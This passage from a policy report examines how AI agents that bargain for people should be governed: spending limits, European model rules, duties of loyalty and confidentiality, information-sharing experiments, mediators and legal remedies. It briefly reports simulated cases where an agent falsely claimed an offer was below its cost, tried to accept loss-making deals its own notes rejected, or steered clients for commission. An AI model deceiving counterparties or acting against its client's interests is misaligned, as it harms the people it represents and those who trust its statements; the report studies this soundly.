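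Thousands of such purchases, however, produce going prices, standard terms and shared ideas of what counts as a serious offer. The clients authorised only their own bargains, yet these terms limit what every agent can get. Baronchelli concludes that we can infer little from permission for individual bargains about who should be able to set or challenge the terms that come to prevail. The buyer can tell her agent to refuse $92, but nothing she tells it will stop other people's agents from treating $115 as the normal shop price.

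He also points to a case from 2011, in which two booksellers on Amazon used software that set each one's price according to the other's. The biologist Michael Eisen found a textbook on flies listed at $23,698,655.93. Both sellers had authorised their pricing rules, but presumably neither wanted that price.

The obvious objection is that markets have always worked like this. Nobody authorised the going price of bread or the custom of tipping, and few people think they should have had a vote on either. If terms were illegitimate just because nobody authorised them, almost every market price would be too.

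Baronchelli's argument is stronger if agents make it harder for people to notice and resist such terms. A person who negotiates for herself sees the usual warranty and can ask for a different one if she dislikes it, but a client who sees only the finished contract may not know that other terms were possible. Custom also used to change through the choices of many different people, whereas a few models might now make most of those choices. These are reasons to worry about agents in particular, but they depend on how agents behave, which we can't learn from his distinction between actor and author.

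### Lawyers, unions and estate agents

Human representatives have long made many decisions out of sight of the people they represent. A trade union can settle the pay of thousands of workers in one agreement. Estate agents also have conflicts of interest, because an agent who gets a small percentage of the price has little reason to wait for a better offer on a client's house. In 2008, Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson reported that estate agents around Chicago sold their own homes for almost 4% more than clients' comparable homes, and left their own on the market about ten days longer.

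Comparing AI agents with perfect self-rule would be unfair, because many people currently decide very little. A tenant who signs the landlord's standard lease makes one choice, to take it or leave it, so she sees 100% of her consequential choices. If an agent negotiates five clauses for her and consults her about two, the share falls to 40%, although she now has a say in two matters instead of one. Evaluators therefore need to report the number of choices the person sees as well as the share, and compare both with what she would have done without the agent.

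Agents could also give people knowledge that only well-paid advisers used to have. The Collective Intelligence Project imagines a state that plans to phase out petrol vehicles. Each citizen's agent would forecast what the plan would cost their household and how it would affect local air quality, and legislators would learn the conditions under which people would accept it. The same kind of forecast could show a tenant what a lease clause is likely to cost her. The organisation admits that such an agent has to represent complicated values accurately and check with the person when necessary, which is harder than predicting the price someone would pay for a car.

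Whether power becomes more or less concentrated depends partly on whom the agents replace. In a town with 20 equally large estate agencies, the concentration index is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. If AI agents from the three companies in the earlier example took over the agencies' work, the index would rise to 0.46, even if every client got a better price. If the agents instead weakened a single listing site with 90% of the market, the index would fall from a starting value of at least 0.81.

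### Evidence that would decide

The two views predict different results, and experiments could tell them apart.

| Test | If people have lost control | If people have gained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give agents to a random half of clients and leave the rest with their usual representative or standard contract | More choices go against the wishes of clients with agents | Fewer do |
| Move clients at random to another company's agent, with the same instructions | The terms they get change a lot | The terms stay much the same |
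| Change what most clients want | Standard terms barely move | Standard terms follow |

The last test comes closest to Baronchelli's worry. Suppose the share of buyers who want a long warranty, and would pay what it costs, rises from 30% to 70%, but the share of contracts with one rises only from 30% to 35%. Contracts have then moved 5 percentage points in response to a 40-point change in what buyers want, a ratio of 0.125. The same test with people who bargain for themselves might give a ratio of 0.5, or it might give 0.1, in which case the agents would have taken very little influence away from buyers.

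Such an experiment has to use many separate markets, because different populations can settle on different conventions. Forty markets with 24 clients each would provide only 40 independent observations of which terms prevail, even though they would include 960 clients.

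## Which rules should bind the agents while they bargain?

Giving clients more say over their terms means changing what their agents may do. A rule can limit what an agent may agree to, how it treats its client and the counterparty, or how the market works. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* That is roughly true of rules made for software, but older contract and fraud law already binds the people and companies who use the agents.

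| Rule | In the bicycle sale | Status at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending limit | Pay no more than $80 | Product feature, tested in simulations |
| Client's approval | Ask before paying more than $80 | Proposed model rule, tested in simulations |
| Care, loyalty, confidentiality | Look for a better price, keep her limit secret | Law for human agents, proposal for software |
| No false statements of fact | Don't invent a rival offer | Law for the people and companies behind the agents |
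| Limits on what agents know | Neither agent learns the other's limit | Tested in simulations |
| Order of offers | A coin toss decides who opens | Proposal; simulations have tested the effect of opening |
| Mediated choice of agents | The marketplace bans a tool | Proposal with calculated examples |
| Equal starting budgets | Every buyer's agent gets the same sum | Proposal; Project Deal used equal budgets |

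### Limits on the mandate

A spending limit protects the client from an agent that agrees to a price she can't accept, and even recent models need one. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had ten models bargain in simulated markets. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 270 price negotiations. In 11 of those 13 cases, the agent had concluded in its private notes that it should refuse. In one of the 11, the item was worth 41.4 to the buyer, and the buyer's agent tried to accept a price of 55 even though it had calculated the loss of 13.6 in its notes.

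A separate check in the software blocked all 13 deals. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, which may have made such slips more common. Even so, a client's limit should be in the payment system as well as in the agent's instructions.

The main drawback of a spending limit is that one set too tight can block a good deal, as when the $80 limit sent the buyer to the shop. A limit on each purchase also doesn't cap total spending, so an agent that may spend $100 at a time can buy five things for $90 each. A weekly limit caps the total, though an early purchase may then block a better one later in the week.

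Price is a poor guide to which deals need the client's approval. If she could resell the $92 bicycle for $85, a mistaken purchase would cost her $7. A $40 concert ticket that she can neither return nor resell puts all $40 at risk. A rule based on the amount she couldn't get back would require approval for the ticket but not the bicycle. However, the agent would have to estimate resale values, and it could get them wrong.

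Banning certain terms, such as automatic renewal or permission to sell the client's data, prevents harm that a price limit would miss. But the client gives up whatever the other side would have paid for the term. If a gym offers $60 off a year's membership in return for automatic renewal, the ban costs a client $60 if she always cancels on time, but may save her several hundred dollars if she always forgets.

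### The European Law Institute's model rules

Fellows of the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that recommends legal reforms, adopted model rules for consumers' AI assistants on April 15, 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules are proposals that no court has to apply.

The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main articles, including Article 6, which requires suppliers to build in a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let consumers opt out entirely. A confirmation model holds a deal until the consumer approves it, while an objection model lets the deal go ahead unless she objects.

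The choice matters most for clients who don't answer. Suppose nine out of ten deals that an agent proposes would gain the client $8, and the tenth would lose her $40. If she never reads her messages, she gets nothing under the confirmation model. Under the objection model, her average gain per deal is

0.9 × $8 − 0.1 × $40 = $3.20

If more than one deal in six is bad, the person the agent represents does better with confirmation than with objection. Objection is therefore better for routine purchases by an agent with a good record, and confirmation for almost everything else.

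Under Article 22, an assistant's actions may not count as the consumer's own if they deviate from reasonable expectations. A buyer whose agent orders 40 bicycles would presumably not have to pay for them all. It is harder to say what should happen if the agent pays $85 despite an $80 limit that the seller couldn't have known about. If the purchase doesn't bind the buyer, the seller or the software company bears the loss.

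At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably, and thought that some liability rules might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission also warned that some provisions may go too far, although he praised the project's contribution to legal certainty. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* does scale businesses' obligations to their size, which may ease the burden on small suppliers.

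Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the project's reporters, lists twelve broader principles for automated decisions. They include human review of significant decisions, traceability, and giving reasons for decisions.

Companies may adopt some of these ideas before legislators do. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a follow-up project with UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, to write standard contract terms. The project is due to end in March 2027. UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting binds nobody until a country enacts it.

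### Duties to the client

Human agents owe their clients some duties even if the mandate doesn't mention them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), which summarises American case law, includes duties of care and loyalty and a ban on misusing the client's confidential information. But it treats a computer program as its user's tool. Article 1984 of the French Civil Code, which Loupia cites, similarly defines a mandate as one person giving another the power to act. The bicycle buyer's software therefore has no legal duties to her, though its maker may, depending on consumer law and its contract with her.

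The European model rules also treat assistants as tools. Tang questioned whether this differs much from treating them as agents, because the rules give assistants several features of agents. The label probably matters less to a client than whether a company has to compensate her when its software does something a human agent is not allowed to do.

A duty of care would require the agent to find out what similar bicycles cost and what alternatives its client has before it makes an offer. This would take some time and computing, but it would prevent careless deals, such as accepting the first price below the budget. Microsoft's due-diligence score is one way to check compliance, but agents with good scores still gave away nearly all the surplus, so a careful process doesn't guarantee a decent price.

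Certification might help. According to Realtid, Anthropic's report on Project Swap points out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The report suggests that AI agents may need to meet equivalent requirements, plus pass a test of whether they have understood their clients. Its comparison of book rankings could serve as that test. A certificate for bargaining skill would be harder to design because scores change with the opponents and the instructions. It would mean little unless the regulator fixed both.

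A duty of loyalty bars an agent from serving someone else's interests. Articles 12 and 15 of the European model rules address suppliers' conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic. A stricter rule would ban commissions, but that could leave clients worse off. In the earlier example, an agent sent its client to a shop that charged $2 more and paid the agent's maker $4.60. If the maker replaced the commission with a $4.60 fee, the client would pay $4.60 to avoid losing $2. But on another purchase the steering might cost her $20, and she can't compare the fee with that loss unless the maker tells her both the commission and the best rival price.

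The same AI company may also act for both sides. Lawyers generally can't represent both parties to a dispute. A similar ban for AI companies would block 46% of randomly matched deals, given the market shares used earlier for three companies. A lighter rule would allow these deals but require the company to keep each client's information from the other's agent.

A duty of confidentiality protects that information. Erdogan and colleagues describe a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if she had to. Her agent needs the second figure to know when to walk away, but the seller's agent could use it to raise the price. Keeping a limit secret also takes consistency, because an agent that truthfully answers no to "Is your limit $70?" but declines to answer when asked about $100 has given the limit away.

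Other agents may also use tricks to learn the secret, as the most aggressive entry in the MIT competition did. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, an interim report that preceded the model rules, includes protection from manipulation among its principles. But an agent that keeps too much secret can miss things its client wants. If it won't reveal that the client needs a bicycle lock, for example, it won't get the seller's spare one.

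### Honesty and fairness to the other side

An agent could meet every duty to its client and still treat the counterparty badly. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) reported on October 18 that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this, citing two people familiar with the company's thinking. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic is looking for "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It is also considering how agents should judge the reliability of other AI systems without becoming ever more suspicious.

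Lawyers are an interesting model because their rules allow a fair amount of bluffing. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* forbid lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. Under the official comment to the rule, price estimates and statements about what a party would settle for don't ordinarily count as such facts. By that standard, an agent that can spend up to $100 on a bicycle could claim that it wouldn't go above $75, but it couldn't invent a rival offer.

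A stricter rule might save some deals. In one simulated negotiation, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4 to a GPT-5.1 agent whose client valued it at 26.6. GPT-5.1 offered 25. Claude worked out its profit in private notes but replied that 25 was below its cost, and GPT-5.1 concluded that the true cost was probably somewhat above 25. It made a final offer of 26, which Claude also refused. The two sides lost a combined surplus of 4.2. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't prove that the false claim caused the breakdown, or that the model meant to deceive.

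A ban on bluffing does a client little harm if it binds both sides, but an honest agent is at a disadvantage against one that bluffs. The ban is easier to enforce on agents than on people, because a marketplace that holds both agents' mandates could check each claim about a limit against the actual limit and flag the false ones.

Some would go further and ask agents to care how the other side fares. Anthropic tried this in Project Swap. According to Realtid, half of the 201 participants' agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading the agent from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the stronger Opus raised the score six times as much.

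Consideration for others therefore seems to leave a client only slightly worse off, at least when colleagues swap books. But the considerate agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that every participant would receive one, according to NDTV Profit. A client might gladly make that sacrifice, or might resent an agent that made it for her, so the mandate should specify whether the agent may do so.

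Honesty may also include disclosing that the negotiator is software. Since 2019, California has banned using bots to deceive people about whether they are dealing with a human in order to sell them something, and Rodriguez de las Heras lists disclosure of automation among twelve principles. Disclosure stops people from thinking they have a human relationship with the other side, but it tends to get the client a worse deal because, as described earlier, people tend to offer less to an AI agent.

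### Why more openness can mean less trade

A marketplace can also decide what the agents know about each other. Erdogan and colleagues varied this information while keeping the models, markets and procedures the same. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in the main experiments each model played against copies of itself.

The clearest results came from a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit. Each buyer submitted a single bid and each seller a single asking price, all at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. In that order, pairs traded at the midpoint of their two prices until a bid was lower than the asking price.

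In one version, each agent knew its own limit and how the buyers and sellers ranked by value and cost. In another, every agent knew everyone's exact limit. The table shows how much of the possible surplus some of the models realised across 30 such markets.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
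| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash, did worse with exact limits. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, each model would have realised more than 99% of the surplus. The surplus disappeared because buyers bid less than sellers asked.

The bicycle sale shows how this can happen. Suppose both agents know both limits, $60 and $100, and each submits one sealed price. If both write $80, they trade, and neither could have done better by changing its own price. A higher asking price would have lost the sale, and a lower one would have brought in less money. But the same is true if both write $65 or both write $95. The agents know that a deal is possible but not which price to choose, so the seller's agent may ask for $90 while the buyer's bids $70, and the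 $40 gain from a sale is lost. If the seller's agent doesn't know the buyer's limit, it has a reason to ask for less than $90, because the buyer might be able to pay only $85.

The prices in the experiment fit this explanation. With exact limits, sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. Trade suffered most in markets where even the last profitable pair of buyer and seller had a large gain to split.

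When agents can exchange several messages, openness makes deals more likely but can make them more lopsided. In bargaining over a single good, Grok 4.7 reached a deal in 80% of negotiations when its agents knew only whether a profitable price existed, and in 100% when they knew both limits. These figures are for negotiations of up to six messages. The researchers scored the balance of each deal as

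4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)²

where *v* is the buyer's value, *c* the seller's cost and *p* the price. An equal split scores 1, and the $92 bicycle scores 4 × 8 × 32/40² = 0.64. Grok 4.7's average score among completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. If every deal had the same split, the better-off side's share would have risen from about two thirds to 96%.

Openness is more useful when the hard part is finding a good trade. When agents swapped two kinds of goods, seeing exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. With ten kinds of goods, seeing exact values helped nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. A bicycle marketplace should therefore probably keep limits secret, while a market for complicated service contracts might let agents see more. One reason for caution is that in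 the simulated car sales of Cosentino and colleagues, sellers' agents knew the buyer's priorities but gained nothing from knowing them.

These were controlled games with known values. The margins of error cover differences between markets, but not how much a model's answers would vary if it played the same market again. But the auction result held when different models played each other. Exact limits lowered the realised surplus in all six pairings the researchers tried, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

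This is no reason to hide the bargaining from the person represented. Openness reduced trade in the auctions because the opposing agents knew the limits before they named their prices. Telling the bicycle buyer afterwards which offers her agent made and refused can't change the price of a finished deal. A transparency rule therefore has to specify who sees what, and when, because facts that are useful to the client can do harm if the counterparty has them.

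It also matters whether only one side gets the information. In a smaller auction test with four models, giving exact limits only to sellers raised the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to buyers lowered it. A marketplace that sells its data to shops but not to shoppers would probably shift money toward the shops.

A trusted third party could use the information without passing it on. Erdogan and colleagues had another copy of the model propose the trade with the highest total gain, which each agent then privately accepted or rejected. In 30 markets where direct negotiation worked better with rankings alone than with exact values, this mediator came close to the maximum total gain when it had exact values. When it had less information, it did worse than direct negotiation. Both clients would also have to trust their limits to a mediator that aims for the highest total gain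 and has no duty of loyalty to either of them.

### Who makes the first offer

The order of offers matters most when the agents have few chances to reply. If a negotiation has only two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. The table shows the average share of the surplus that GPT-5.1's sellers kept in completed deals.

| Messages and information | Seller opens | Buyer opens |
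| --- | --- | --- |
| Two, only whether a deal is possible | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| Two, exact limits | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| Six, exact limits | 74.5% | 32.6% |

For the $40 bicycle surplus, the two figures in the middle row come to about $39 and 16 cents. Having more information doesn't by itself make up for going second. When the buyer opened a two-message negotiation, giving the exact limits only to the seller left the seller no better off with nine of the ten models.

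A coin toss would give both clients the same chance of opening, but the loser of the toss would still get a bad deal. That is tolerable for someone who trades every week, but much less so for someone selling her only car. Allowing more messages narrows the gap within each deal but adds some delay, and it didn't help everyone. With six messages and exact limits, Grok 4.7's sellers still kept 98.7% when they opened and 17.4% when they didn't.

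### Mediators who influence the choice of agent

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening before bargaining begins, when people decide which agents to use. A mediator, such as a marketplace, could ban certain tools, pay people to choose some designs over others, recommend a choice to each side, or control what each side knows when choosing.

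In the main example, two parties negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the bargaining more efficient but also shifts power towards the second party.

| Choice of agents | First party | Second party | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
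| Strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Without a mediator, the parties end up in the first row. Both would prefer the second row, but each does better by switching to a cheap model, whatever the other does. If the marketplace bans the tool, they end up in the third row. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party drops from 3.90 to 3.85. A payment of 0.10 from the first party would leave both better off than in the first row, so a mediator who wants every client to gain has to arrange compensation as well as the ban.

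A promised payment can also change what agents choose without ever being paid. Suppose two parties' agents can communicate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. Ordinary language is worth 5 to the first party and 3 to the second, the fixed format is worth 3 and 5, and each loses 2 if they choose differently. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to either party if it chooses ordinary language and the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then the best choice for each, whatever the other does, so both choose it and nobody collects the bonus. But the mediator has also decided who gets 5 and who gets 3. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest a fairer method, in which the mediator picks a format at random and recommends it to both. Each party then gets 4 on average.

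They concede that bans can stifle innovation or lead people to get around them, and that payments need an authority able to enforce them. Another objection is that the tool in their example looks up market prices, which a careful agent for the bicycle buyer ought to do. The mediator may also have interests of its own. A marketplace that earns a percentage of every sale has reason to prefer agents that pay high prices.

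The numbers in these examples are simplified for illustration. The two researchers also built a case study from data on bargaining language models, but a marketplace would have to estimate what each combination of agents is worth to its own users. Those values would change whenever a company released a new model.

### Equal starting budgets

Another rule, which *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses, would give each person's agent the same starting budget for auctions. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a similar auction, in which shipwreck survivors divide an island's goods by bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. He considered the result fair if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle.

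Suppose ten tenants share a washing machine and their agents bid for times. A rule that gives each agent 100 tokens a month to bid, instead of letting it bid dollars, prevents wealth from deciding who gets a slot. In dollars, a well-paid tenant might offer $10 for Saturday morning while a nurse with less money offers $6, even though it is her only free morning. With tokens, the nurse's agent can bid 70 for Saturday morning while the other tenant's agent spreads its tokens over several other times.

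A ban on resale can also prevent a trade that both would like. If he would pay $10 for her slot and she would give it up for $8, the ban leaves them both worse off. Allowing resale lets money affect who gets the slot, but she would receive at least $8, whereas in a dollar auction she would get nothing. Equal tokens with resale therefore seem better than a dollar auction or tokens without resale, unless the tenants object to money settling the matter at all.

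Tokens work only for things that a group or a platform hands out itself. The bicycle seller has a dealer's offer of $60 and no reason to accept tokens. Equal treatment would also serve people with greater needs badly, since a tenant whose illness means daily washing could run out of tokens by the tenth of the month. Somebody would have to check identities too, because a tenant could otherwise register three agents and get 300 tokens.

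Equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bargaining. In Project Deal, Anthropic gave everyone the same $100, but people with the weaker model still got worse prices. To equalise bargaining power, a marketplace would also need to give everyone the same model. Its clients then couldn't choose a better agent, and any quirk of that model would affect every deal.

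## What can people do about a bad deal afterwards?

Rules for bargaining won't prevent every bad deal. If the bicycle buyer regrets the $92 her agent paid, she first needs to know whether the purchase binds her. If it does, her options for changing or undoing it depend on what went wrong and who the seller is.

### Is she bound?

A human agent with actual authority, either express or implied, can bind a client. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) illustrates express authority with an order to buy two concert tickets at up to $400 each, and implied authority with a standing order for the usual groceries. An agent can also bind a client without actual authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes ostensible, or apparent, authority, which arises when the client's words or conduct lead the other side to believe that the agent may act and the other side reasonably relies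 on this.

Suppose the buyer set a limit of $80 and her AI agent paid $85. A human agent would have had no actual authority to pay that much. But if she gave the AI agent her account and payment details, and the seller didn't know about the limit, the seller could argue that the agent had apparent authority.

She could also adopt the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If she learns what the agent did and then rides the bicycle to work for a month, she has probably ratified the deal. She can't keep the bicycle and reject the price, because ratification covers the whole deal. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, a ratification doesn't bind someone who didn't know the material facts and didn't realize she was missing them. Those facts have to be about the agent's act, such as the price, so the seller's secret $60 limit probably wouldn't count.

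It is unclear how much of this applies to software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that legal agency requires the agent to agree to act under the client's control, which software doesn't do. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems.

American statutes reach much the same result by treating the software as a tool. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), two electronic agents can form a contract even if no one knew what they did or reviewed the terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the act, and concludes that AI shopping agents can probably bind their users.

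UETA dates from 1999, and the Uniform Law Commission shows no sign of updating it soon. The commission's *ULC 2025 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2025) lists three newly approved acts and its *Annual Meeting 2026* lists seven drafts, none of which amends UETA. Individual states can still change their own versions.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 by the United Nations commission UNCITRAL, takes a similar approach. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated system's output counts as. Without one, the output counts as the action of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Under the optional Article 8, however, the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

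Under this rule, the seller could hold the buyer to the $85 payment unless he had reason to know about her limit. She might escape an order for 40 bicycles, because a shop should be suspicious of such an order from someone who has only ever bought one. The European Law Institute's model rules for consumers are more generous to her, because they are based on what consumers can reasonably expect of their assistants. UNCITRAL's version also protects the seller's reliance. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide that the law leaves claims against the company supplying the software to other rules, so a buyer who has to pay the seller may still have a claim against that company.

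None of these rules helps with the original $92. The buyer's agent stayed within its mandate, and courts generally don't ask whether a price was good. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he hadn't known the other side would be trading under a mistake. The trading platform had breached its contract by reversing the trades.

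### Errors

A buyer who types 11 instead of 1 while ordering from a shop's bot has better protection than one whose agent overpays. Under section 10 of UETA, an individual can avoid the effect of an error she made while dealing with another person's electronic agent if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly tell the other side about the error, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used or benefited from it. A shop can't remove this protection through its terms and conditions, but it can keep the protection from applying by showing a confirmation screen.

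The section refers to an error "made by the individual", and the official comment limits the rule to human errors and leaves a machine's errors to other law, usually the general law of mistake. The Arizona State Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* has the same wording as the section. The rule covers a buyer who mistypes an instruction to a shop's own assistant, because that assistant is another person's electronic agent, but not a buyer whose own agent misread her clear instructions. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section more broadly and suggests that it may let people escape purchases their agents made if they had no opportunity to correct an error, but the text gives little support for that.

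Another part of section 10 could be more useful to people with agents. If both sides have agreed to a security procedure and only one follows it, the side that followed it can avoid the effect of a transmission error that the procedure would have caught. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving each agent a verifiable record of its authority, which could serve as such a procedure. If the record showed a maximum of one bicycle and the shop's software skipped the check, the buyer could avoid a garbled order for 11. This section probably wouldn't help with a bad price, because overpaying isn't a transmission error. A visible spending limit might still defeat the seller's claim that the agent appeared to have authority, but it would also show the seller how much he could ask for.

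Companies can define errors for themselves in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose a courier company and a supplier agree that their agents may order up to ten bicycles at a time. The courier company privately limits its agent to $80 per bicycle but sets no limit on the number.

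| An outcome is unexpected if it | One bicycle at $85 | 40 bicycles at $80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls outside the limits in the contract | no | yes |
| Is one the parties could not reasonably expect | probably not | probably yes |
| Departs from the limits the user set | yes | no |

The third definition protects the company if its agent disobeys, but it leaves the supplier with a risk it can't see. The supplier would presumably charge more to accept that risk. The draft covers only contracts between businesses, and according to the draft, the terms would need adjusting for consumers.

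### Fourteen days to withdraw

The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 usually lets consumers in the European Union withdraw from a distance contract within 14 days without giving a reason. It is the only general remedy here that covers plain regret. For goods, the period starts on delivery. The trader has to refund the price and standard delivery, while the consumer normally pays for the return and for any loss of value from handling the goods more than necessary to inspect them. If the trader fails to inform the consumer about the right, the consumer has up to 12 more months to withdraw.

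The bicycle buyer has no such right if the seller is a private individual, because the directive covers only purchases from traders. The tenants can't use it to leave a lease, since it excludes contracts to rent a home. Other exceptions include custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, and hotel rooms, car hire and leisure services booked for a specific date. A person whose agent books the wrong hotel may therefore be stuck with it. The exception for public auctions applies only to auctions that consumers can attend in person, so it doesn't cover typical online auctions.

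Since June 19, 2026, a 2023 amendment to the directive has required traders who conclude distance contracts through an online interface to provide a clearly labeled withdrawal function, usually a button, throughout the withdrawal period. The button saves the consumer from writing a letter, but it does little for someone who never visits the website because her agent did the shopping.

The Portuguese consumer organisation DECO argues in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025) that consumers too often don't realise an automated system has formed a contract. It wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to set specific rules on automated contracts, including explicit consent mechanisms.

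American law has no equivalent for ordinary online purchases. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day cooling-off rule covers certain sales at homes and temporary locations, but not sales made entirely online. Many shops accept returns voluntarily.

Even where withdrawal is available, it mostly catches deals that are worse than no deal, like the cancellation test described earlier.

### Complaints to platforms and card companies

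A marketplace can settle disputes that aren't worth taking to court. eBay's Money Back Guarantee, for example, covers items that don't arrive or don't match the listing, but not a buyer who finds out that the seller would have accepted a lower price.

Card companies also reverse charges, but American law treats a card payment as unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A client who gave her agent the card will have trouble meeting that definition. American Express plans to go further. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company had announced protection against mistaken purchases by registered AI agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* still describes this protection as a future one, which depends on the agent having sent the company the customer's authenticated intent. It would presumably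 cover a bicycle bought in the wrong size, but probably not one bought for $92 by an agent that could have paid $72.

A complaint form achieves little if the other side can ignore it. The European Union closed its platform for online shopping disputes on July 20, 2025. According to the regulation that abolished it, traders agreed to take part in only 2% of complaints, or about 200 cases a year across the EU.

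When an agent makes a deal, it can be harder to prove what was agreed and who authorized it. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* raises the question of what happens when nobody can explain either. The association sells dispute resolution, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the worry is reasonable. The original messages and a dated copy of the agent's mandate would settle many disputes quickly.

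### A vote before the deal takes effect

A single buyer can decide for herself whether to complain, but when one agent bargains for a group, somebody has to decide whose objections count. American law has several ways of deciding this when the representative is human.

The simplest example is a vote on a union contract. The union's negotiators reach a tentative agreement with the employer and send the terms to the members for a vote. If the members accept, the contract binds everyone in the bargaining unit, including those who voted against it and workers who aren't union members. If they refuse, the negotiators resume bargaining or the union calls a strike. Federal law doesn't generally require this vote, so the members' right to one depends on the union's own rules.

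A vote can catch a deal that the representative wrongly thought acceptable. In September 2024, union leaders recommended a contract to about 33,000 Boeing machinists that would have raised pay by 25% over four years. Almost 95% of those voting rejected it. The machinists also rejected a second offer, then accepted a 38% rise after more than seven weeks on strike. They lost seven weeks' wages to get the better contract, a loss that a tenant threatening to reject a heating system wouldn't face.

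Whether union members can reject a deal negotiated for them depends on the voting rules. In 2018, 54% of voting UPS workers rejected a national contract, but turnout was only 44%. Their union, the Teamsters, declared it ratified anyway, because its constitution required a two-thirds majority to reject an offer when fewer than half the members voted. The union abolished that rule in 2021.

A fair vote with full turnout would still fail the three tenants who are moving out, because it counts how many people prefer a deal, not how much they gain or lose. Members also vote on the whole package at once, so they can't keep the heating and ask for a fund to compensate the three.

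### The duty of fair representation

The union's duty of fair representation gives outvoted workers some protection. The Supreme Court established this duty in *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), after a union that excluded Black railway firemen negotiated a contract to push them out of their jobs. The union was the firemen's legal representative whether or not they wanted it to be, so the Court held that it had to represent them without hostile discrimination.

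A worker who thinks the union has breached this duty can complain to the National Labor Relations Board or sue, generally within six months. Under *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), the worker must show that the union's conduct was arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith. The remedy may include compensation.

The duty is a weak check on the quality of a deal. In *Air Line Pilots Association v. O'Neill* (1991), pilots complained that their union had ended a strike on worse terms than they would have got by giving up. The Supreme Court assumed this might be true and still ruled for the union. It held that a settlement would breach the duty only if it fell so far outside a wide range of reasonableness that it was irrational. This leniency makes sense, because representatives who faced a lawsuit over every compromise would find it hard to make any.

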